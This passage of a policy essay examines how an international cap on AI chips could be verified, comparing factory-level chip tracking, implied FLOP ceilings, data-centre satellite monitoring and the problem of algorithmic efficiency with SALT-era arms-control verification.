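A worldwide agreement on chips would also have to extend legal protection for satellite monitoring to many countries. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari analysed 33 arms control treaties in *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* All ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means, such as satellites, were in treaties between two rival parties, and so were all seven bans on concealment.

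### Counting chips at the factory

It may be better to count chips at factories than at data centres. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Three companies make the fast memory used with them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. Belfield compares the AI supply chain, where many steps have between one and three manufacturers, with the Nuclear Suppliers Group's export-control list, where each item of equipment has between six and 59.

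Inspectors would follow each chip through manufacture, testing, packaging and installation, and record where it ended up. Inspectors at Votkinsk similarly monitored what left a missile plant. Koopmanschap and Barten think controlling new chips would be enough for now, because nobody can secretly build a factory that makes the best ones. The system would also still work if the agreement later had to cover smaller clusters, since inspectors would already be tracking every chip.

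Chips made before the agreement are harder to account for. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million to the companies that own them, but this doesn't establish which buildings they are in. About 1.1 million of the rest went to China and 3.4 million to other owners, some of them unknown. Koopmanschap and Barten expect further tracing to leave about a million unaccounted for, and treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is still worryingly high, because a million H100s in one place would nearly match Colossus 2.

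Even a small accounting error would matter. If the world total were wrong by 1 per cent, that would be about 202,000 chips. Brought together, that many H100s at 40 per cent utilization could reach 10²⁵ FLOP in less than two days. A 1 per cent error in the count of Soviet missile launchers under the 1972 freeze would have been about 24 launchers, too few to change the nuclear balance. (The hidden chips would probably be scattered, and a government that collected them would risk being noticed.)

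Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically stay in use for only a few years. A hidden stock would therefore gradually become less useful if no new chips were diverted to it, which would help inspectors.

Tracking has political weaknesses too. China is developing its own chip industry, and inspectors would need access to it. Developers can also rent chips in a country outside the agreement, as the UN board warns. Taiwan could not easily join the agreement as an ordinary member. It is not a party to the NPT, but it accepts international nuclear inspections through an arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for chips.

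So the most promising way to count chips depends on inspectors inside factories, which SALT did not require. This weakens the argument that governments should cap hardware because they can check it from outside, but it supports the more modest argument that inspectors would find chips easier to count than computing operations.

### The FLOP ceiling behind a chip cap

A cap on chips also limits the total computation, even if the agreement never mentions FLOP. If an owner has *N*<sub>i</sub> chips of type *i*, each with a peak rate of *r*<sub>i</sub> FLOP/s, the most they can perform in time *T* is

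$$F_{\max} = T\sum_i N_i r_i$$

In the same way, the limits in SALT II implied a maximum number of warheads, which was the number of launchers multiplied by the number of warheads each type of missile could carry.

As an invented example, suppose an agreement limits a company to 100,000 H100s. Over a year they could perform at most

$$10^5 \times 10^{15} \times 3.15\times10^{7} \approx 3.2\times10^{27}\ \text{FLOP}$$

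An actual training run would be much smaller than the ceiling. At 40 per cent utilization, the chips perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the year. If the company uses 30 per cent of that for training and the rest for answering customers, training takes 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If a third of the training compute goes to its largest model, that model uses about 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, one twenty-fifth of the ceiling. START I's counting rules also overstated American warheads, but in 2009 only by a factor of about 2.7.

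A chip cap would not stop the company from changing those proportions. The company could stop serving customers and use every chip to train one model, which would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about three days. A cap that left 100,000 chips for ordinary use therefore could not prevent a training run of that size.

The total computation that a cap on chips allows also grows with time, because each chip can keep running. SALT II's warhead limits did not grow this way, and a silo allowed ten warheads in 1979 was still allowed ten in 1985. A cap on chips therefore limits total computation only over a specified period.

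A chip cap is a strong safeguard for small clusters that inspectors leave alone, but a weak one for large data centres. If 16 H100s need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, they would need 2,000 years to reach 10²⁷, the level at which Aguirre and Miotti would ban training. Inspectors therefore don't need to examine the code to know that a cluster of that size, working alone, can't reach the banned level.

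### Same building, faster chips

A satellite image can show a data hall but not the chips inside. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that images are of limited use for tracking the spread of computing power because it is hard to determine the number and type of chips from them. The Federation of American Scientists study also notes that satellites cannot see chips, but it supports using images to check construction and roughly estimate a site's capacity.

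Capacity in megawatts is only a rough guide to computing speed, as Epoch's figures for three of the largest sites in late 2026 show.

| Site | Power for computing | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 790 |
| Colossus 2, Memphis | 946 MW | 1,112,000 | 1,180 |
| Stargate, Abilene | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 1,240 |

The Indiana site has the most power and the least computing speed of the three. A cap on each site's megawatts would be relatively easy to check from outside, but it would favour whoever had the most efficient chips.

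Computing speed at a single site can grow much faster than power use. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that this data centre in Nebraska had the equivalent of 199,000 H100s in September 2026, on 237 MW. It projects 904,000 on 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, so computing speed would grow 4.5 times while power grew only 1.7 times. American officials had a similar problem after 1972, when the Soviets put a much larger missile into silos that stayed within the agreed limit.

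For this reason a cap cannot simply count chips. An owner could replace each old chip with a faster one and stay within the number. Scher and colleagues instead count in H100-equivalents, using a score that multiplies a chip's operations per second by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its score is

$$989 \times 16 = 15{,}824$$

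in trillions. Switching to eight-bit numbers roughly doubles the speed and halves the length, which leaves the score about the same. An owner therefore can't make a chip count for less by rating it at a different precision.

This unit is sensible, but using it requires knowing which chips are in the building. A serial number or factory record would show that, but a satellite would not. SALT II's negotiators also had to assign numbers to types of missile, but their analysts could learn what each type could do by watching flight tests, whereas a new chip doesn't have to be tested where others can watch.

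The draft would also ban research on more efficient AI chips. Such chips would use less electricity for the same work, so a hidden data centre could be smaller and give off less heat.

### Civilian and military work under one roof

Silos had another advantage for SALT's negotiators: they had no other use. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, August 2026) applies Vaynman and Volpe's work on dual-use technology to AI. Vaynman and Volpe consider a technology's distinguishability, which is how easily an outsider can tell its military uses from its civilian ones, and its integration, which is how deeply it is embedded in ordinary industry and military activity. Silo-based missiles were distinguishable and separate from civilian life. In biotechnology, the same fermenter might make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and the factory around it may be full of commercial secrets.

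Daley places AI data centres between the two. They are large and use a lot of power, so they are easier to find than a fermenter. But one cluster may serve researchers, paying customers, intelligence analysts and the armed forces. Andersson Sundén and colleagues similarly contrast the nerve agent sarin, which has no civilian use, with AI chips, which can train either a medical model or a cyberweapon.

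Supporters of a hardware cap could reply that it could count every chip regardless of use, as SALT II counted every silo of a given type whatever it held. This would remove the need to tell uses apart. But a tight cap would also leave fewer chips for hospitals and businesses, while SALT's limits on silos took nothing away from civilians.

A count of every chip would also have to include those in secret buildings. Intelligence agencies and armed forces may have clusters above the 16-chip threshold that have nothing to do with AI. Scher and colleagues would let these sites use more automated monitoring and admit fewer foreign inspectors. They recognise that other members might find this unfair. The exception would also weaken checks at sites where a government might prefer to hide a forbidden project.

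Daley's main argument is about what the inspectors would learn. To check that a training run stayed below a limit, they might ask about chip inventories, connections, utilization and network traffic. From the answers they could work out how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do national-security work. This is the trade-off that Coe and Vaynman found in earlier arms control, but Daley thinks it can feed on itself:

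- A government that fears spying restricts what inspectors can see.
- The restrictions leave the other side less sure that it is complying.
- Opponents of the agreement at home use that uncertainty to demand more intrusive inspection.
- The demand makes the first government more afraid of spying.

Better AI could speed up this cycle, because the software that helps inspectors detect violations can also extract secrets from data that looks harmless. Records of which chips are out of service, for example, might reveal how reliable a country's computing is. Governments would also have to worry about what future software could find in data they hand over today.

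He illustrates the politics with the test-ban talks of 1963, when Khrushchev offered three inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt to accept, not seismologists' calculations. The treaty signed that year left out underground tests, the ones that needed inspectors. This fits the argument from SALT, because here too governments limited what they could check from outside.

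Daley analyses a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China that would require each side to declare training runs above a set amount of computation, measured in FLOP. Chip inventories would be only one way of checking those declarations. A simple cap on chips would need less information, since inspectors could count serial numbers without asking about code or workloads. His argument is therefore partly a reason to prefer a chip cap.

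Inspection would still carry a security risk. The UN board says transparency and security conflict most where basic facts, such as a site's location or computing capacity, could reveal other strategic information. A chip register would list exactly those facts. In 1972 the United States could use its own estimate of Soviet silos in place of a declared count. No outside estimate of chips is nearly that good, so a government that declared its chips would be telling its rival something it didn't already know.

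Daley proposes "filterable" monitoring systems, which would reveal whether a country is complying and as little else as possible, and would let the inspected country check what they collected. The UN board, like Baker and colleagues, suggests running sensitive checks on jointly guarded computers. Neither idea has been proven against a hostile government. Estimates for building checks into the chips themselves range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

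### Better algorithms on the same chips

A developer who cannot get more chips has a stronger reason to use its existing ones better. The number of warheads similarly grew under the 1972 freeze, although the United States had chosen to build MIRVs before it. AI developers were likewise improving their algorithms long before anyone proposed a cap. A cap could speed up this work or slow it down. Companies would put more money and people into efficiency, but researchers also need chips to test new methods.

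Even the existing rate of progress would be a problem for a cap that depends on finding data centres. Suppose that training a dangerous model within a year would take a site with 100,000 H100s today. If the computing needed falls threefold each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a site with 10,000 would be enough after about 2.1 years. A site of that size is near the limit of what satellites can reliably pick out. After 4.2 years a site with 1,000 would be enough, and its cooling equipment would look like a supermarket's.

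Belfield says that large improvements in algorithms or in training across scattered sites would make his proposals much less worthwhile. Daley thinks training computation is reasonable to monitor in the near term but not permanently, and expects an agreement to change what it measures as the technology changes. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that the cycle of change in AI is six to 24 months, whereas inspection procedures for chemical weapons have changed little since 1997. A chip agreement meant to last six and a half years, as SALT II was, would probably need several new thresholds before it expired.

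Scher and colleagues would therefore also restrict research on algorithms. Without that restriction, the 16 H100s that their draft leaves unmonitored would in four years be able to do work that takes about 1,300 today. The agreement could lower the threshold to eight H100s and then to one, but it would eventually have to cover ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be wrong to try.
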